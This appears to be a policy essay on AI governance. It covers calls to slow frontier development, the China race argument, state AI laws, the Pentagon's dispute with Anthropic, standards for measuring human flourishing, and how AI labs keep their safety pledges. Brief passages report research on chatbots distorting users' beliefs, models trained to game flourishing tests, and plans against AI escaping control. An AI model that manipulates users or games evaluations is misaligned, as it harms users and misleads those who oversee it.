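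That is a small reduction, and the calculation includes only people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that if future generations count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. But if the worst plausible disaster would kill a million people, even preventing it with certainty would not justify losing 20 million. People who disagree about delay therefore often disagree about how bad an AI disaster could be.

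Many proposed duties would cause little or no delay. A company can publish its safety plans while it works on a cure, and a study of how chatbots affect friendship would not hold up any medicine.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

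His plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that the direction was correct but the details needed work (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

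These statements answer the charge that only outsiders who don't understand the technology want to slow it down. They don't prove that pacing would work, and some insiders doubt it. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July employees' statement even though he thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

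David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also suspected the companies of wanting to limit their exposure to lawsuits. Sacks is right that any company may stop, but its rivals could carry on, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

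On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation that would go further, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

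### Whether restraint would help China

Trump rejected the calls to slow down mainly because of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland the day after Amodei's essay appeared. China's government has also refused to slow down, and its companies have narrowed the gap with American ones. If flourishing includes freedom, a slowdown that let an authoritarian government take the lead could do more long-term harm than the race itself. Amodei shares this fear and wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China.

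How strong this argument is depends on how much a country gains by winning. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and that winning is worth 100 units to it. Racing also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost the country 1,000 units:

Gain from racing: 0.30 × 100 = 30

Loss from racing: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

The country does better by holding back. But if winning were worth 200 units, the gain would be 60 and the country would race. A leader who believes that the winner takes everything will therefore accept great danger. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more detailed model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. In that model, a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to see disaster as worse, but cutting off its chips doesn't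 have the same effect.

Each country would also need to know that the other was keeping its word. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors could go inside, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, but neither country has agreed to anything like that for AI. They have, however, agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

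The argument about China is strongest against a limit on the pace of development that applies only to American companies. It is much weaker against duties to disclose risks or report accidents, which take little time. European rules already apply to any Chinese company that offers its models in Europe.

### Rules that protect large companies

Vance warned in Paris that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that expensive requirements would crush new companies and might also threaten open-source models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's products.

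Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence for this fear. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU in the week after enforcement began. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, whereas the heaviest duties in California's and New York's AI laws begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that start-ups still dispute whether these thresholds spare them the burden.

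There is little good evidence on what the new state AI laws cost because they are recent. In 2021 the European Commission forecast that complying with its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. But the forecast covered products such as software for screening job applicants, not frontier models.

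Anthropic's spending on evaluators gives a rough idea of what thorough inspection could cost. The American Conservative reports that the company will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That would equal 0.4% of revenue for a developer bringing in $50 billion a year, but 40% for one that had just reached the $500 million threshold. Neither state requires a contract of that size, but a higher threshold for inspection makes sense because the same expense would burden smaller developers far more.

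Limits on pace are harder to design fairly. Limits that bind only the leading companies let a smaller lab catch up and create the same danger, while limits that bind everyone protect the leaders' position. Antitrust officials also might not let competitors agree on a pace. Legislation could settle that, and public officials, rather than the companies, could set the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but doesn't want the head of the company winning the race to set the pace.

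### Conflicting state laws

A company that sells the same model throughout the United States may have to follow different rules in each state. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana who supported the June draft of the federal AI bill, warned that the country could fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", MeriTalk reported. She favours preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

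Trump tried to curb state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such laws. He also called for a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. But a president can't repeal a state law by himself, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

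The three state laws on frontier AI safety still conflict only modestly. They largely overlap, and a developer could meet all their reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one. The argument for a single national rule is stronger for the dozens of other state AI laws, which cover many more businesses.

Opponents of preemption reply that Congress might block state laws and put little in their place. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, called it unacceptable to stop states from protecting workers. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said states had served as "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. The states' settlement with Meta is a good example.

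### The Defense Department's action against Anthropic

Civil libertarians fear that accountability to "humanity" will in practice mean control by whoever claims to speak for it, such as government officials or a company's unelected trustees. The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic tests whether their fear of control by officials is justified.

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of defence work. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply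 Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied the company proper notice and a hearing. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the department's whole justification was a four-page memo. An official wrote it after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging, and based it on the false premise that Anthropic kept secret access to its models. Lin added that the government could still buy from someone else.

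In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

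Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials who support Anthropic warned that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" and would discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

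The dispute gives civil libertarians good reason to worry, because officials penalised a company for keeping limits it considered part of its mission. But they did so under existing procurement laws. In June the administration also used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models for a few weeks, because no law dealt specifically with AI safety. Rejecting new duties would leave officials with all these powers. A well-written law could specify what evidence they need and give the company a hearing before they act. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would need strong safeguards, because a badly written law would give officials another way to punish a critic.

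The dispute also shows why some people distrust companies that appoint themselves guardians of the public good. Voters can remove a president who wants autonomous weapons but have no such power over Anthropic's board. Lin's remark about buying elsewhere offers a reasonable compromise, in which the company may refuse the work and the government may buy from another supplier.

Both fears apply even more strongly to flourishing than to safety, because people disagree more about what flourishing requires. An official with the power to approve a chatbot's personality could impose her own idea of a good friendship on millions of adults. A law that only required the company to publish how its chatbot affects users' friendships would let users judge for themselves.

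## Can long-term flourishing be turned into a usable standard?

A law requiring companies to publish how their chatbots affect friendship would have to specify how to measure that effect. The companies' missions offer little guidance, because "benefit humanity" rules out almost no decision. A board could defend releasing a model early because it might bring a cure sooner, then a year later defend holding one back because that might prevent an attack. It could likewise defend a high price as a way to fund safety research, or a low price as a way to let poorer people use the product.

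Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, contrasts this vagueness with an ordinary fiduciary duty. In the New York case *Meinhard v. Salmon*, Meinhard and Salmon were partners who shared the lease on a building. The landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court could hold that Salmon had breached his duty because it knew whom he owed it to and what he had concealed. OpenAI's charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Latsonas doubts that a duty this broad could bind anyone. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, also objects that such missions can justify almost anything. He wants companies to write specific, measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents and tie staff bonuses to them.

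Broad wording has the advantage of covering problems that its drafters didn't foresee. Courts can also define a vague phrase case by case, as they have with "reasonable care". But Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined how a public benefit corporation must balance its duties. They may not get the chance for years, because so few people can bring a case.

### What a usable standard needs

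Suppose a company promises that its AI companion will "help people connect". Nobody could catch the company breaking that promise. To make it usable, the company would have to add five things:

1. An indicator, such as the hours a week that users spend with friends.
2. A baseline, such as the hours that similar people spend with friends if they don't have the companion.
3. A time horizon, such as two years after people start using it.
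4. A way to attribute the change to this company, since rival products, phones and housing costs also affect friendship.
5. A decision that depends on the result, such as withdrawing a feature if time with friends falls by more than 5%.

Laws on catastrophic risk can use a threshold such as 50 deaths because people agree on what a death is and that it is bad. A standard for flourishing needs a more elaborate indicator.

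### How the Global Flourishing Study measures a good life

The Global Flourishing Study, run by researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities with the polling company Gallup, is the most ambitious attempt to measure flourishing. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) defines flourishing as the degree to which someone attains "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", including the person's surroundings. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, and planned to question the same people every year for five years.

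The main index uses 12 questions, two for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People rate from 0 to 10, for example, how strongly they agree that they are content with their friendships and how often they worry about paying for normal monthly expenses. Average scores ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, with the United States at 7.11. Some of these gaps may reflect how readily people in different cultures give high marks, so changes within one country are probably more informative than rankings of countries.

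The researchers know that people disagree about what is good, so they start from what most cultures have in common. They left political and community life out of the index because they expected less agreement about it, though the full survey asks about some of these subjects. The index could therefore rise if AI made people cheerful and healthy but left them politically powerless.

*The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) accepts that no measure of flourishing can be complete and that the survey mostly uses a single question for each aspect of well-being. People also drop out. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.0% of participants answered the second survey and 53.6% the third, with only 12.9% remaining in Hong Kong. Those who missed the second survey had started with slightly lower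 scores (7.06 against 7.16), so the researchers give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who tend to drop out.

The study therefore provides a good indicator and a baseline for whole countries, but it can't yet be used to attribute a change to an AI company. Padgett and colleagues mention a possible set of questions on digital well-being, and asking which AI products people use would be a cheap addition. However, a standard for long-run outcomes would need the same questions asked for decades. Gallup is now conducting the fourth survey, and any later ones depend on funding.

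### What AI companies publish about their effects

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* is the company's own account of how it defines success against its charter. One of its five pillars is that AI expands prosperity and human flourishing, which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page describes as growth that "empowers every person to pursue a good life". In the foreword, Daniela Amodei's examples of progress include the World Health Organization's Africa office, which now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a full day. That example has an indicator, a baseline and a clear cause. However, it measures office work, and faster reports don't necessarily mean more patients survived.

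Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) comes closer to measuring flourishing. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and questioned 624 of them again in September. According to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), time spent with Claude was almost unrelated to well-being, but people who felt in control of their use tended to report better lives. Over the six months, users' average confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24.

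The drop among young adults could be an early warning, but the survey can't show whether AI caused it. Anthropic found no sign that changes in Claude use explained the decline, and some young people may have found the move from university to work difficult. According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, the study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, and Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales. People who cut back on Claude were also more likely to skip the second survey. Zhang and colleagues handled this problem better in their study of Character.AI. They lost a similar share of participants, but kept in their analysis 108 returning participants who had given up chatbots.

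For an affective use study published by OpenAI, a team at the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people to test how features such as a chatbot's personality affect loneliness and dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 1.5 million people out of a billion weekly users.

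Economic effects are no easier to attribute. Anthropic notes in its labour-market research that studies of industrial robots reach opposite conclusions about jobs, even with hindsight. Its Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for, but Anthropic (2026) had to change the index's methods in June because chat transcripts no longer captured how people use AI. It would be difficult to track changes over thirty years with an indicator that needs rebuilding after a year.

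The choice of economic indicator can also determine whether a company meets the standard. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. In the scenarios with the fastest growth, society becomes far richer while knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. In those scenarios, a company would succeed if judged by national income but fail if judged by knowledge workers' economic security.

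Outside researchers have begun to ask their own questions. Anthropic (2026) let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only grouped results. The company could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but it agreed to let them publish findings it disliked. This arrangement makes the findings more credible, but nobody has to change a product because of them.

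### A small effect on a billion people

Suppose a chatbot with a billion users lowers their flourishing by an average of 0.02 points on the 10-point scale. No user would notice. The total loss would be:

1,000,000,000 × 0.02 = 20 million points

In the Global Flourishing Study, people working for an employer scored 7.20 on average and unemployed people looking for work scored 6.51, a gap of 0.69. If losing a job accounted for that whole gap, the chatbot would do as much harm as putting this many people out of work:

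20 million ÷ 0.69 ≈ 29 million

Now suppose researchers want to detect the effect by giving the chatbot to one group and withholding it from another. Individual scores in the United States typically differ from the average by about 1.66 points (the standard deviation). By a common rule of thumb, each group would need about:

16 × (1.66/0.02)² ≈ 110,000 people

The two groups together would be larger than the entire Global Flourishing Study. A trial with 1,000 people in two equal groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 points, fifteen times as large. Asking everyone the same questions before the trial would reduce the number of people needed, but the trial would still have to be very large.

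Comparing people who already use the chatbot with people who don't would be cheaper. But if users were even slightly lonelier to begin with, that difference could outweigh an effect of 0.02. Many people also use several chatbots, which makes it harder to tell which company's chatbot caused an effect.

The company is in a much better position to find out. It could invite 1.1 million users to a trial of two versions of the chatbot, and if one in five answered the survey, it would have the 220,000 people it needed. Companies routinely test product changes on large numbers of users, so they can tell what effect a particular design choice has over months. Nobody can run a similar trial on the combined effect of every AI company over thirty years, because there is no society without AI to compare with ours.

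### Wales's commissioner for future generations

People who aren't born yet can't choose a representative, so anyone who speaks for them has to guess what they would want and in practice answers to whoever made the appointment. Israel abolished its commissioner for future generations and Hungary weakened its own, but Wales has kept a milder version of the role for about a decade.

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 applies to more than 50 public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government. Each must set and publish objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. They must also think about the long term, try to prevent problems, consider how their objectives affect one another, work with other organisations and involve the people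 affected.

Ministers track national progress with about 50 indicators, but the Act doesn't make any one council responsible for a national outcome such as healthy life expectancy. The Auditor General for Wales examines whether each body followed the required way of working when setting and pursuing its objectives, so Wales judges each body mainly by its procedures.

Welsh ministers appoint the Future Generations Commissioner for a seven-year term. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how they make decisions and recommend changes. A body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same aim. It must also publish its response. The commissioner can't overturn a decision or fine anyone.

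Reviews have found that public bodies support the Act but have changed less than hoped. In 2021 a committee of the Welsh parliament criticised short-term funding, which makes long-term planning difficult. The Auditor General concluded in 2025 that the Act had influenced public bodies but had not produced the system-wide change it was meant to bring. Courts have done little to enforce it. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act against a school closure, and described its central duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

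The commissioner's best-known intervention was against a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in 2019 because of its cost and the damage it would do to the environment, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. The Act may have strengthened the case against the road, but a government short of money might have cancelled it anyway.

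A legislature could apply much of this design to AI companies. A frontier developer would set objectives under the legislature's goals, an outside commissioner could review its decisions, and an auditor would check its procedures. That would demand more than Delaware law does of a public benefit corporation. The commissioner would need a legal right to see internal research, since companies keep far more secret than Welsh councils do. The commissioner's recommendations would probably carry less weight with a company, because chief executives, unlike ministers, don't have to face voters if they ignore them.

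### Whose idea of a good life

The Welsh goals came from an elected legislature, but an AI company works in many countries with different ideas of a good life. A test that scores AI models on flourishing shows how much those ideas can change the result. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) started from the six domains of the Global Flourishing Study and added faith. It put 1,229 questions to 28 models and used other AI models to grade the written answers. The best model scored 72 out of 100. The scoring uses a geometric mean, which penalises imbalance. If there were only two domains, a model with 90 in one and 10 in the other would score √(90 × 10) = 30, compared with an ordinary average of 50.

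*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) later graded 20 models twice on a revised set of 807 questions, first by general criteria and then by Christian ones. The average score fell from 78 to 61, with faith dropping from 79 to 48 and health only from 80 to 75. One question came from someone struggling to forgive a friend. An answer that recommended forgiveness for the person's own emotional healing scored well by the general criteria but badly by the Christian ones, because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping and left out any moral obligation.

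Both tests grade only what a model writes, not how it affects the people who read it. Hilliard and colleagues also exclude job losses from their test. Still, the pattern in the scores suggests that a common standard would be easiest to agree on for health and hardest for faith and happiness.

Another approach is to protect people's ability to choose their own lives and correct their mistakes. A Christian and an atheist who disagree about forgiveness both need accurate information and the freedom to stop using the chatbot. People in 2080 may want things nobody can predict now, but they will almost certainly want to be able to undo bad decisions they inherit. Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act similarly requires public bodies to meet today's needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet their own.

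Researchers can measure some aspects of long-term flourishing. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, shift their values or lead them to act against their values. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. These rates measure risk, and the company could not confirm how many people were harmed. In Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, the Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations.

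Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, apply a related idea to companies that deploy AI agents. They argue that making AI go well is a "wicked problem", one with no agreed definition and no final test of whether a solution has worked. They would therefore judge a company partly by whether it helps others notice failures and recover from them, for example by providing monitoring tools. They tried their indicators on Microsoft's public documents, which can show what the company offers but not whether customers use it.

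Skytland and colleagues object that putting individual autonomy first is itself a worldview. They are right, but a standard based on choice requires less of people who disagree than one that ranks ways of living. Even a believer who values obedience above autonomy needs to be free to follow her faith.

A more serious difficulty is that people can give up their independence willingly. Anthropic found that users in the worrying conversations had usually asked Claude to tell them what to do and readily accepted the answer. A company could respect every choice its users made and still leave them isolated. Protecting choice is still a better minimum standard than any list of outcomes, but companies should also have to measure outcomes such as loneliness, so that people know what they are choosing.

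### Setting goals or requiring good procedures

An outcome standard is based on how people's lives turned out, and a procedural standard on how the company made its decision. Procedural standards are easier to enforce because a court can check this year whether a board studied the risks to friendship and consulted the people affected, without having to separate the company's effect on friendship from that of phones.

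AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* argues for procedures that protect rights. The group, which investigates the social effects of algorithms, objects to multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous future population, because the result looks more precise than it is and can outweigh any right people have today. It prefers assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights, with the people affected taking part. That would stop a company from using a speculative benefit in 2100 to excuse an injury today. Assessing rights still requires judgement, though, and a company that wrote its own assessments could skew them in its favour.

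Companies can also follow a procedure without letting it influence them, which is one explanation for the slow progress in Wales. With a goal, people can at least check whether anything improved, but once a company's reputation or bonuses depend on a number, its staff have a reason to raise it however they can. For example, Anthropic found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine their judgement. Approval fell below the usual rate when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, but it stayed high among those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?*, the paper on these results, suggests a tension between what users like in the short term and what empowers them in the long term. A company that used approval as its measure of flourishing could improve its score while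 doing more to undermine users' judgement and lead them to act on false beliefs.

A survey average can rise even if nobody's life gets better. Suppose 80 users rate their lives at 8 and 20 rate theirs at 3, for an average of 7. If half the unhappy users leave and the company surveys only those who remain, the average becomes:

(80 × 8 + 10 × 3) ÷ 90 ≈ 7.4

Companies could also train models to write the kind of answer that a flourishing test rewards. Outsiders can make gaming harder by choosing the indicators, keeping some test questions secret and continuing to study people who stop using the product.

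The most workable standard combines a required procedure with a measured result. For example, before giving its chatbot a warmer personality, a company could publish a limit on how much users' loneliness may rise before it withdraws the change. Independent researchers would then compare users of the new and old versions for a year and publish their findings. If loneliness rose past the limit, the company would have to withdraw the change or explain publicly why it had not. A regulator could enforce each step without defining a good life, and people in 2046 could look up what the company had known about its effect on their friendships.

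## Do companies keep their promises when it costs them money?

A company that promised to withdraw a popular feature if it made users lonelier might have to give up revenue to keep its word. The best guide to whether it would is how AI companies have treated their existing promises, most of which concern safety. Researchers have scored these promises in three large studies, but the studies rely mainly on what companies publish, and publishing a document costs much less than giving up a product. Decisions to drop a pledge or hold back a model reveal more about companies' motives, but there are only a handful.

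### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, researching risks to society and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

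*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

Companies tended to do best where a promise cost them little. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half the companies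 had no models that made either and got full credit anyway.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies had promised to publish reports on their models but not evidence that they were meeting the other commitments, and a company with good security has reasons to keep the details secret. A high score is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. Some companies would have taken the same steps without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

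The scores are little evidence that a company's legal structure mattered. Each indicator is worth about 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI beat Google by two indicators and Microsoft by three. Two researchers scored every company separately, and at first they disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company. Given that much disagreement, a gap of two or three indicators is no reason to think that OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust made either company keep its promises better than two ordinary corporations.

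### What safety frameworks commit companies to

In its safety framework, a company should say what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

By these criteria, a good framework states how much risk the company will accept, a measurable warning sign, and the safeguards required once that sign appears. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided until its filters stop 99.9% of attempts to use the model that way. An outsider could check whether the company had kept that promise.

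Few real frameworks are this specific. The 12 companies' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

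The scores are low partly because the benchmark compares AI companies with airlines and nuclear plants, which have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing the AI companies with each other is fairer. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, triple the typical company's score.

This study measures what companies promise, so a careful company with a vague plan would score worse than a reckless one with a detailed plan. But vagueness also makes it harder to tell whether a company has kept its word. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate", nobody can show that it broke the promise. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. It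 is also unclear what would count as violating a framework under California's law.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or escaping human control.

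In this edition, the institute added indicators on how companies respond to serious incidents and how they govern military use, which concern conduct more directly than most of the others. But the grades depend heavily on the reviewers, who chose their own weights and whose individual marks are confidential. The institute also campaigns on the dangers of AI, and some of the reviewers share its views. The institute's record of which promises companies have changed is more useful here than its grades, because other people can check it.

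The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. These grades are weak evidence that an unusual legal structure helps, because the company's structure is itself one of the four indicators in that area. The other three concern whistleblowing. Anthropic therefore gets some credit for having a trust, whether or not the trust has ever changed a decision. None of the index's 37 indicators measures a slow harm such as loneliness.

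According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The voluntary system was weakening before governments had built anything lasting to replace it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Whether money always wins

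In a November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque examines whether legal structure affects what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do, and concludes that it doesn't, because all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favour of their financial interest. The main reason is that training and running AI systems costs so much that the companies must keep raising money. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, so it spent about $1.04 for every dollar it took in.

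In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to give campaigners new tools, such as shareholder activism and the disclosure rules for public companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) gives corporate structure more weight, but it also describes companies that combine profit incentives with nonprofit oversight as internally conflicted.

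Lévesque is probably right that financial pressure pushes companies away from their missions. The claim that money wins every time is much stronger, and one clear case of a company giving up a lot of money for its mission would refute it. Anthropic could afford to do this, because it has enough cash to survive a few months' delay to one product, even with its huge commitments to buy computing power.

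Such cases are hard to recognise, because a company that cares only about profit will sometimes hold back a dangerous product too. Suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of fixing it first. An early release carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the company $6 billion in lawsuits and lost customers:

10% × $6 billion = $600 million

Suppose waiting to release a model would cost a company $500 million, and releasing it now carries a 10% chance of an accident. If the accident would cost the company more than $5 billion, a purely selfish company would wait. If it would cost only $4 billion, the expected loss would be $400 million, and the selfish company would release the model. Waiting would then mean sacrificing $100 million on average. Outsiders seldom know these figures, but they can ask what each decision was likely to cost and who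 made it.

| Date | Company | Decision | Likely financial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI | Ended its status as a benefit corporation | Small |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons | Access to more military work |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them | Less risk of falling behind |
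| 2026 | Anthropic | Weakened its promise to pause on its own | Less risk of falling behind |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Withheld Mythos from general release | Lost sales of unknown size |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales delayed by a few weeks |

### Google's weapons pledge

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, and it let the Maven contract lapse. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google lacked some of the certifications it needed, so it might well have lost anyway, but it withdrew at least partly because it could not be sure the work would fit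 its principles.

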